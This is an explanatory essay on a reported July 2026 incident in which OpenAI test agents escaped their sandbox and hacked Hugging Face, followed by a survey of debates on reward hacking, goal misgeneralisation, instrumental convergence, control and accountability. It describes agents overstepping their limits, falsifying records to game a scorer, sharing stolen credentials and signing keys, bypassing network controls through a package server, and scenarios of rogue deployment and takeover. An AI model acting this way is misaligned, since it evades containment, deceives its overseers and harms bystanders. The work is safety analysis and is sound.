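| Goals adopted from other agents | Agents put the group's projects ahead of their own exercises | Agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on |

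The most striking evidence concerns persistence. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% figure counts each exercise once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

An exercise that no model has solved may still be solvable. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which is more than the share OpenAI's models had never solved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer accepted some flags that agents obtained by other routes.

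The test environment also contributed to the incident. OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet but connected them to a server that had internet access. Agents in separate tests shared that server and, until early July, the same credentials for it. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes, but not against agents that could find and combine several unknown flaws.

OpenAI had also left out protections that it uses in its products, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. After the incident, the company built a test of how often the model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and scaffolding from OpenAI's products could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold.

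OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These automated systems check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the estimate is for the monitors as they were in August, when OpenAI already knew what had happened. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June they had let the run continue.

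OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but OpenAI's summary calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

### Limits of the investigation

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because the company invited them back twice to examine more data. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

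OpenAI set the scope, which covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted this narrow window. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company responded and the later attack on its own systems. The account of the early signs, the trends in training and the estimate about monitoring therefore come from OpenAI alone. The company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

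OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

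Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The three investigators could not read that much material, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. They could not run the main research model themselves because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

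The message count is more reliable than the number of attackers or the breakdown of motives. It comes largely from matching patterns in the board's text, while the other two depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

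## The view that an agent's own decisions are a separate hazard

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, presents an early version of this view. Norbert Wiener argued against a popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the best-known program of this kind, rejected Wiener's conclusions.

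Wiener thought people might not understand such machines until long after the machines had acted. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. An operator with a working off switch is just as helpless without knowing in time when to use it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener argued, they need to check beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

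The bottle factory does not resist its owner, however, and a badly specified conventional program could cause the same bankruptcy. Wiener came closer to the idea of resistance in a comparison with slavery, observing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to protect themselves, protect their goals and acquire resources. He defined these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

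*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't win any more games once it is switched off, so a capable one would act to stay on, even though nobody had given it a goal of surviving. Omohundro expected such a system to "treat any barriers as problems to solve".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the argument for this view its standard form. The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought it to a wider public in a 2019 book. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and his colleagues applied it to AI design. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it, because they saw agency itself as the danger.

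### The argument in five steps

These writers differ in detail, but their case has a common structure:

1. An agent selects its actions by the results it expects from them.
2. The result it was trained towards can differ from the one people want.
3. Greater competence then brings about the wrong result more effectively.
4. People who correct or stop the agent would prevent that result, so oversight becomes one more obstacle.
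5. The harm therefore grows with the agent's ability and resists correction.

Omohundro supported the opening premise with a theorem from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources travelling in circles. According to the theorem, an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it maximises expected utility. That means scoring each outcome by how desirable it is, weighting the scores by probability and choosing the action with the highest total. Omohundro expected competition and self-improvement to push AI systems towards this ideal.

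Trained models may never become consistent expected-utility maximisers. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) assumes expected-utility maximisation in his proofs but doubts the argument that optimisation must produce it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not consistent maximisers, since some raised ethical objections and soon dropped them. But an agent's own decisions can be a separate hazard without consistent maximisation. The agent only has to choose many of its actions for their effects, for long enough to do damage, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack did that for days.

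### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm makes actions that led to a high reward more likely in future. The algorithm receives the reward as a number, without the designers' reason for awarding it. If an unintended behaviour earns a higher reward than the intended one, training will favour it once the agent happens to try it.

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known case, an agent they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course.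 The agent never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

Here greater skill clearly led to a worse result. A less skilled agent would have missed the timing and might have done better by racing. Other agents have exploited the way their designers measured success. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Omohundro had foreseen this type of failure in his example of a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to maximise an internal count of games won, it can increase the count without playing.

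One can call all of these specification faults and rewrite the reward. The boat's designers, for example, could have rewarded progress along the course. But these faults differ from the billing program's bad date comparison because training actively searches for behaviour that scores well. A designer therefore cannot count on a gap in the reward staying unused, and a better search will find gaps that a weaker one missed.

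Russell's extreme example of this is a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad doubts that modern systems would be so literal. He gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same aim and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused and explained why the harm would defeat the purpose. Thorstad argues that Russell's scenario assumes designers must write the goal as a crude formula, whereas language models learn a good deal about morality and human intentions from their training.

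The break-in at Hugging Face, a month after Thorstad's June 2026 paper, weakened this reply. Many of the agents involved acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, so they understood what people wanted well enough to state it. A model's answer to a question about a hypothetical plan is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when a task looks impossible and a forbidden method is available. Breaking into a company to pass a test is still very far from giving humanity cancer, so Thorstad's main point stands.

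### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the researchers' intention exactly. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

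The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right, which was apparently easier.

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that died or got stuck had lost the ability to play, while one that missed the coin and reached the end of the level had kept the ability but was using it for something else. They argue that an agent that keeps its ability can use it to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas one that loses it can cause only accidents of incompetence.

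They also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall beside which the coin had always stood. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. The training method used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. One training run with a perfect reward had thus produced one wrong goal in the agent's behavior and another in the critic.

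The paper also gives the distinction a mathematical form. Let τ be the path that a system takes. A goal-seeking agent may have produced it, or a "device", which is just a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or device. If the system earns little reward but p_agent exceeds p_device, the system has misgeneralised its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares, using paths they had constructed to represent goal-seekers and devices. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that a goal-seeker had produced a path leading efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised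 route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments. Nobody can yet run it on an agent built from a language model.

The CoinRun agent was easy to repair. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that the agent learned to find the coin anywhere even if the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent kept learning in the altered levels without any more information about rewards.

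The first two repairs depended on knowing which coincidence to break. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position mattered because they had set it themselves. A company that trains a model on billions of examples does not have a list of the coincidences in them. Thorstad answers that this variety is the remedy, because a system that has met a very broad range of situations has fewer ways to misgeneralise. He adds that the published examples mostly come from very simple systems. If he is right, greater competence makes a wrong goal less likely, though it also makes a system better at pursuing a wrong goal if it has one. The CoinRun experiment cannot show which effect is stronger in a large model.

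### Instrumental goals

The boat and the CoinRun agent did not interfere with anyone who tried to stop them. Holders of this view base their claim that oversight becomes an obstacle on instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving almost any other goal. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep operating even if it places no value on its own existence.

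Bostrom built the general argument from two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might have no goal except counting the grains of sand on a beach. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. If people change an agent's goals, it will stop working towards its present ones, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

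An agent can pursue an intermediate goal without having an instinct to do so. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for that reason, and pointed out that most people file a tax return without feeling any drive to. A more intelligent agent is also more likely to notice that an intermediate goal would help. For example, a weak disk-cleaning agent might never work out that losing its key to the server would stop the clean-up, while a stronger one could realize this and make a spare key.

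In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will do what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because doing so would delay the milk.

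Gallow then tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices she would be more likely to make. In a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to favour either. Over a series of choices, however, he found that she is biased towards preserving her desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open for later.

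A simple case illustrates the bias towards keeping choices open. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and may take only one. If her desires are random, the first prize has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she will let it pass four times out of five.

This result is weaker than it appears. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so other things being equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A preference for open options can therefore work against survival. Gallow found no general bias towards self-preservation, resources or better technology, and judged the convergence thesis "mostly false", with some grains of truth.

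Tarsney's reply defends part of the thesis by defining power more carefully. Consider an agent choosing between two branches, A and B. From each branch it can bring about certain lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities over the final outcomes. Write L(A) and L(B) for the lotteries available on each. If A offers every lottery that B offers and some more besides, A gives the agent more power. Then for any goals at all, expressed as a utility function u:

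the highest expected u in L(A) ≥ the highest expected u in L(B)

Adding lotteries to an option never makes the best one worse, and for some goals it makes the best one better. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose A, which offers the extra lotteries, than B. If A extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

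Survival roughly fits this definition, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get much the same result as a destroyed one. Free information and general-purpose resources such as money or computing power also fit, with some idealisation. The spare key fits too, since an agent that has one can leave it unused and do whatever an agent without one can.

Tarsney acknowledges that this predicts little. Most real choices involve trade-offs, so neither branch offers everything the other does. For example, making the spare key takes time and might lead the administrator to shut the agent down. He proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. Predictions become more reliable as an agent gets closer to absolute power, because it then faces fewer trade-offs.

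Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than it seems, because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow often lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. For her, surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from being destroyed, so neither option contains the other and Tarsney's result does not apply. Both philosophers also assume random goals, which nobody gives to a real agent. When critics objected to his results, Gallow agreed that the assumption of random goals was the one to question, and asked which distribution of desires they would use instead. Nobody can answer that from theory, because it depends on what training does to a model.

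Goal preservation matters most for the argument about oversight, and on this point Gallow agrees with Bostrom. He grants that an agent inclined to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change them. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Researchers have since tested language models for resistance to shutdown.

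### How far the argument reaches

Some of the strongest objections concern the size of the harm. Thorstad separates three claims that are often treated as one: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will seek power, and that it will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Misalignment also comes in degrees, so a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless.

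Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point using nation states, which seek power without trying to destroy every competitor. An agent that gives even modest weight to people's welfare might stop well short of causing a catastrophe.

These objections weaken the case for expecting extinction much more than the case for a separate hazard. An agent that makes itself one spare key has treated a safeguard as an obstacle, even if it seeks nothing further, and a date comparison in a billing program cannot do that. Someone could therefore accept everything Gallow and Thorstad say about superintelligence and still think that agents need different safeguards from billing programs.

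The experimental evidence is less developed than the theory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. It rated the evidence for reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The main weakness was realism, as none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The review covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the agents that attacked a real company in July 2026.

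### Five differences from a bug

The view implies that an agent's unwanted decision differs from an ordinary bug in five respects.

| | Ordinary bug | Agent's unwanted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A mistake in the code or the specification | A learned tendency to pursue something people did not intend |
| Effect of more capability | A faster computer makes the same mistake sooner | The agent finds more ways to reach the unwanted result |
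| Dependence between failures | Programs fail together if they share a fault or meet the same difficult input | Copies of a model share its tendencies and can also help one another |
| Response to safeguards | None | The agent may look for a way round |
| Repair | Engineers correct the fault and test again | Developers retrain or restrict the model, then test whether the tendency remains |

An agent's bad decisions differ from ordinary software errors in cause and repair, but so do the failures of other systems that use neural networks. A camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun may also rely on a neural network with no faulty line of code to correct, and nobody would say it had escaped control.

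Shared failure predates agents, since Knight and Leveson's separately written programs also failed together far more often than chance would predict. But agents can communicate with each other. In July 2026, one agent found working credentials and posted them, which immediately made them available to hundreds of others. Using one agent to check another relies on the two not cooperating to defeat the check, and an engineer who measured only how often each agent failed alone would miss the danger that they might.

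Thorstad's argument about broad training suggests that more capability can also reduce the hazard as well as increase it. A more capable disk agent might recognise that the old folder holds the company's invoices and leave it alone. More capability increases the hazard only when the agent's aim is wrong, or when it understands the company's wishes and disregards them.

The argument depends mostly on the remaining point, the response to safeguards. In early July 2026, OpenAI's responders fixed one flaw in the package server and rebuilt it, but within days agents in new tests had escaped through other flaws. The repair had closed one route without changing the agents' tendency to look for others. By contrast, when AECL corrected the Therac-25's handling of edited prescriptions, the software could not look for a way around the correction. Other faults remained in the machine, but they had been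 there all along.

Engineers have experience with opponents who adapt, because human attackers probe computer systems every day. Security measures usually assume that the attacker is an outsider or an employee whose access the company can limit. In this case, the company had built and started the attackers itself, and was paying for the computers they ran on.

### Readings of the July 2026 incident

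People who hold this view believed they had predicted the incident. A week after OpenAI disclosed its role, Helen Toner (2026), the director of CSET and a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected such an event and that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent it. She called this an open secret among developers. Toner therefore wants regulators to stop treating AI companies as software vendors and to treat them more like laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where the work is dangerous before any product is released. She suggests testing a company's best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of only before a release.

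Toner wrote a month before the detailed accounts came out, and she described the agents as trying to steal the answers. The outside investigators later disputed that motive, but their correction does little to weaken her argument, because either way the agents were seeking a pass they had not earned.

Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, went considerably further in an essay at the end of August, which gave her personal view and not that of METR or her fellow investigators. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. She was surprised by how many had worked together, by their attempts to falsify records and by their willingness to help one another. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own exercises, because the results might help the group.

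Cotra compared the incident with the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from that earlier behaviour to a full AI takeover. She was describing changes in behaviour, such as how many agents cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their plans were, and how much they deceived. "More than halfway" is her impression, not a probability, and there is no agreed scale for checking it.

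She thinks another change of the same size could lead agents to try hard to keep a "rogue deployment" going, meaning agents that run covertly inside an AI company and outside its control. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of this by the end of February 2027, about six months after her essay. To take over, the covert agents would also have to compromise the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer models, while the company handed more and more of its work to those models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the newer models too.

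The most interesting part of Cotra's evidence is that the agents were willing to sacrifice their own scores. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have let the others take the risks. Cotra reads the behaviour as a sign that agents can adopt goals larger than their own tasks. OpenAI explains it more modestly, saying that it had trained the research model to collaborate and that the model did so more widely than intended. The two explanations are compatible, since anyone who accepts the argument about misaligned goals would expect training to produce some tendencies by accident.

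Other parts of the incident fit Cotra's forecast less well. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer but, as she acknowledges, made little effort to hide from people. Their projects also served a test that would soon end, whereas a rogue deployment would need a purpose that outlasted any one task. She says the agents could probably have hidden much better if they had been concerned about human investigators. For the same reason, she doubts that the next warning will be as clear, so a few months without one would be only weak evidence against her forecast.

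## The view that "rogue" AI is ordinary engineering failure

Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to outplay him, but he did not think it supported Wiener's warning. Replying in *Science* four months after Wiener's article, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in. He thought any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that followed from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, reproduces the central passage.

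Samuel held this view for the next two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he praised an earlier paper in which Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. In a covering letter, he feared that recent developments would have fed Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

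Samuel's subsidiary intentions are close to the instrumental goals that worried Omohundro and Bostrom. Samuel considered them harmless because a programmer had written the rules for deriving them, but nobody writes such rules for a language model. OpenAI found two examples of goals derived without such rules when it searched its training records after the July 2026 incident. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original and copied the answer. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a site that offered no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time.

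Training rewarded both agents. Samuel's principle holds in one sense, since OpenAI supplied the tasks, the software and the reward. But no one at OpenAI had written a rule in favour of break-ins. The company learned only afterwards how training had encouraged them, which shows that people can put something into a machine without knowing it.

Present-day defenders of Samuel's position make separate arguments about technology, security and responsibility. A reader can accept one and reject the others.

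### Control as an engineering task

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest technical argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term leaves room for AI to have major effects. They claim that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

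Narayanan and Kapoor look to control methods that other industries already use. These fall between the two options often discussed, a model so well aligned that it needs no supervision and a person who approves every step. Auditors examine a system before release, and monitors watch it afterwards. Circuit breakers halt it when it leaves set limits. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. If the disk agent's key had worked only on temporary files, the invoices would have survived even if the agent misjudged them. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, makes a similar point about an agent that deleted a database at the software company PocketOS. The agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Restricting access has the great advantage that nobody has to understand the model's reasoning.

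Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has behaved well in minor tasks. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They add that buyers have reason to avoid badly controlled systems, which make too many errors to be worth paying for.

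The behavior of OpenAI's agents resembled the paperclip example, but the result was less reassuring. In May they reached the internet without permission, in late June they took over a server, and on 27 June the staff who investigated let the run continue. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to care, and more expertise than almost any buyer of AI will have. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI never released the research model, and that its product safeguards made attacks far rarer in later experiments. But the agents did their damage during testing, when developers should catch a bad system. Testing before release can protect customers, but it didn't protect Hugging Face, which was a bystander.

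Least privilege ran into a different difficulty, because engineers misjudged what a harmless-looking permission allowed. After the takeover, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs and limited the requests that agents could send to the package server. On 8 July, agents built another message board there by writing messages into folder names. Wijk and colleagues note that this took only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install software. Engineers still had remedies. Separate servers would have closed the channel, and OpenAI later removed the package server from the research environment.

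Another standard remedy is to add layers of protection. OpenAI concludes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and recommends several independent controls for each thing it wants to protect. Extra layers help more against accidents than against an agent that can beat them one at a time. If each of two barriers fails with probability p on any trial, independently of the other, an accident gets through only when both fail at once, which takes about 1/p² trials on average. An agent that can hold its position after beating the first barrier needs an average of about 1/p attempts for each, or 2/p in all. If p is one in a thousand, the accident takes about a million trials and the agent about two thousand.

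OpenAI's agents held their position in this way. Earlier agents had left a stolen signing key, and code for using it, in a part of the package server that anyone in the environment could read. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found both and made themselves administrators again. Layers of defence are still worth having, especially if a monitor can send an intruder back to the start. But an engineer who multiplies the layers' failure rates, as one might for worn parts, will overestimate the protection.

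### The incident as a security failure

Security specialists disputed the word "rogue" as soon as OpenAI disclosed its role. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He added that the agent had cheated without using a wholly new method of hacking, and that it was probably slightly reckless to let it get so far.

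In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) collected similar judgements. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, saw the incident as a containment failure that happened while OpenAI had the safety features switched off. Jake Williams of IANS Research observed that a report of an escaped model can also be read as an admission that the sandbox was badly built.

Klonick thinks the models "escaped because someone left the door open", and she is mostly interested in who gains from the more dramatic version. A company that describes its models as clawing their way out of containment is both apologising and advertising, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. She borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for warnings that double as marketing. She does not think OpenAI staged the breach, but she worries that lawmakers who accept its framing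 will demand kill switches for overpowerful machines and neglect duller measures, such as independent audits of how companies contain the models they test.

She wrote a month before the detailed accounts appeared. Those accounts support her points about monitoring and the lack of outside oversight, but the image of an open door is too simple, because the agents had to find unknown flaws in the package server before they could get out.

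In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) uses OpenAI's technical report to support the view that the incident was an ordinary engineering failure. Modern web browsers run untrusted code in sandboxes, and their designers assume that something will eventually break out, so they add further barriers and alarms. OpenAI did not plan for a breakout when it let all the agents use one package server. Because every agent could write to the server and read from it, they could use it to exchange messages. Horatau expects most medium-sized organisations to recognise these failings in their own systems.

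He also blames a poor clean-up for the signing key that agents found on 19 July. OpenAI's chronology suggests that better detection would have mattered more than better cleaning. It dates the theft of the key to 13 July, a week after the clean-up, when nobody at the company had yet noticed that agents had broken into the rebuilt server.

Weak security explains how an AI agent got out of its sandbox, but not why it tried to. Horatau could answer that a security engineer doesn't need to know why, and should simply assume that code is hostile. That is good advice, but an engineer who follows it is treating the agent as a possible intruder, which already puts it in a different class from a program with a bug, even if the defences against intruders are decades old. The hostile code that browser designers fear comes from human attackers, and no one sandboxes a billing program in case it looks for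 a way out.

The history of such testing is also evidence that poor isolation isn't the whole explanation. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people had done it for years. The models had become more capable. Saxe still thought OpenAI should have cut the test off from the outside world completely. The model isn't the whole explanation either, since OpenAI's models had never solved nearly all the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Horatau rightly calls most of the reported capability a joint property of the model and its environment.

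James Lewis, writing for the policy institute CEPA, tries to settle the matter by definition. He argues that machines have instructions, and that intent would mean a machine deciding independently to serve its own interests, which he says has never happened. Nobody says a Tesla "went rogue" when it misses a stop sign. But Lewis also grants that programs work out which course of action best fulfils their objectives, and sometimes write the code to carry it out. That is nearly enough to support the argument for a separate hazard, because the agents at Hugging Face did not need interests of their own to look for a way around a barrier.

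Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* illustrates how little the two sides differ in practice. The security company rejects OpenAI's account of why the incident matters, but it still tells defenders to prepare for autonomous systems that operate outside their expected parameters.

### Who answers for an agent

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he took a question about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he said he would resist the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he was chairman. He said AI companies had announced that agents broke loose, but the audit trails (records of instructions and actions) later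 showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) presented a more careful version of this view in November, in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They describe the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional safeguard failures for which a company is accountable. Agents can act for a long time without approval, but people at OpenAI set their goals and limits. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between 26 May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and 29 July, when the company found a last copy of the research model still running. In that time, staff saw several warnings and chose to resume the tests after a takeover. Nguyen and colleagues also find it telling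 that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

They advise investigators to begin with these decisions. They warn that starting with the model's behaviour may help the company's defence, because the company can then present the event as novel and unforeseeable.

The timeline has one error that favours their case. It links the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June. Wijk and colleagues counted those agents and messages between 8 and 13 July, on a board that did not exist in June. Letting the run continue was still a bad decision, but the responders had not seen traffic on that scale when they made it.

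Nguyen and colleagues also assert that no evidence suggests the agents could not be controlled. This is fair if it means OpenAI could end the runs once it decided to. The claim is harder to defend if it is about containment, because OpenAI tried to contain the agents on 5 and 6 July while continuing the tests, and the agents escaped again within days.

### Whether the agents did as OpenAI told them

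The published record of the attack on Hugging Face does not support Ferguson's claim. He may know of other cases that do, since he was speaking of "a lot of these circumstances" and did not identify the audit trails he meant. OpenAI had told its agents to hack software inside the test and had removed the filters that would have stopped them, but it calls their other actions unintended. The company has an obvious interest in that description, but the outside investigators reached a similar conclusion from the agents' own reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents that knew the attack was out of scope joined anyway because they thought helping the board's research into cheating would be broadly useful, and because they were inclined to help their peers.

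The journalist Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, offers a different defence. He argues that the agents' actions were unexpected but not restricted, and that "rogue" should mean independently doing something prohibited. At Hugging Face, however, they were restricted. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from reaching the internet, and the agent got round them through the package server. Higgins was writing mainly about later disclosures that agents had broken into government websites, for which the public record is thinner. Even so, according to the New York Times report he relies on, the systems had orders to collect data and, when they struggled, turned to hacking, which those orders did not tell them to do.

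Ferguson's claim holds on a looser reading. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and earlier training had rewarded similar conduct. Woodward's remark that the system did what it was asked is true in the same sense. But read this loosely, the claim covers almost anything. A salesman who forges orders to meet his quota is also doing what his employer asked, if the request is described broadly enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. He was willing to call the agent rogue in that sense, without assuming it had malicious goals of its own.

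### How the law treats an unplanned act

In US consumer law, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, and a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. A company that gives its agents too much access, or promises safeguards it does not run, may break this law without intending harm. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, expects businesses to need permanent logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. He also cites reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

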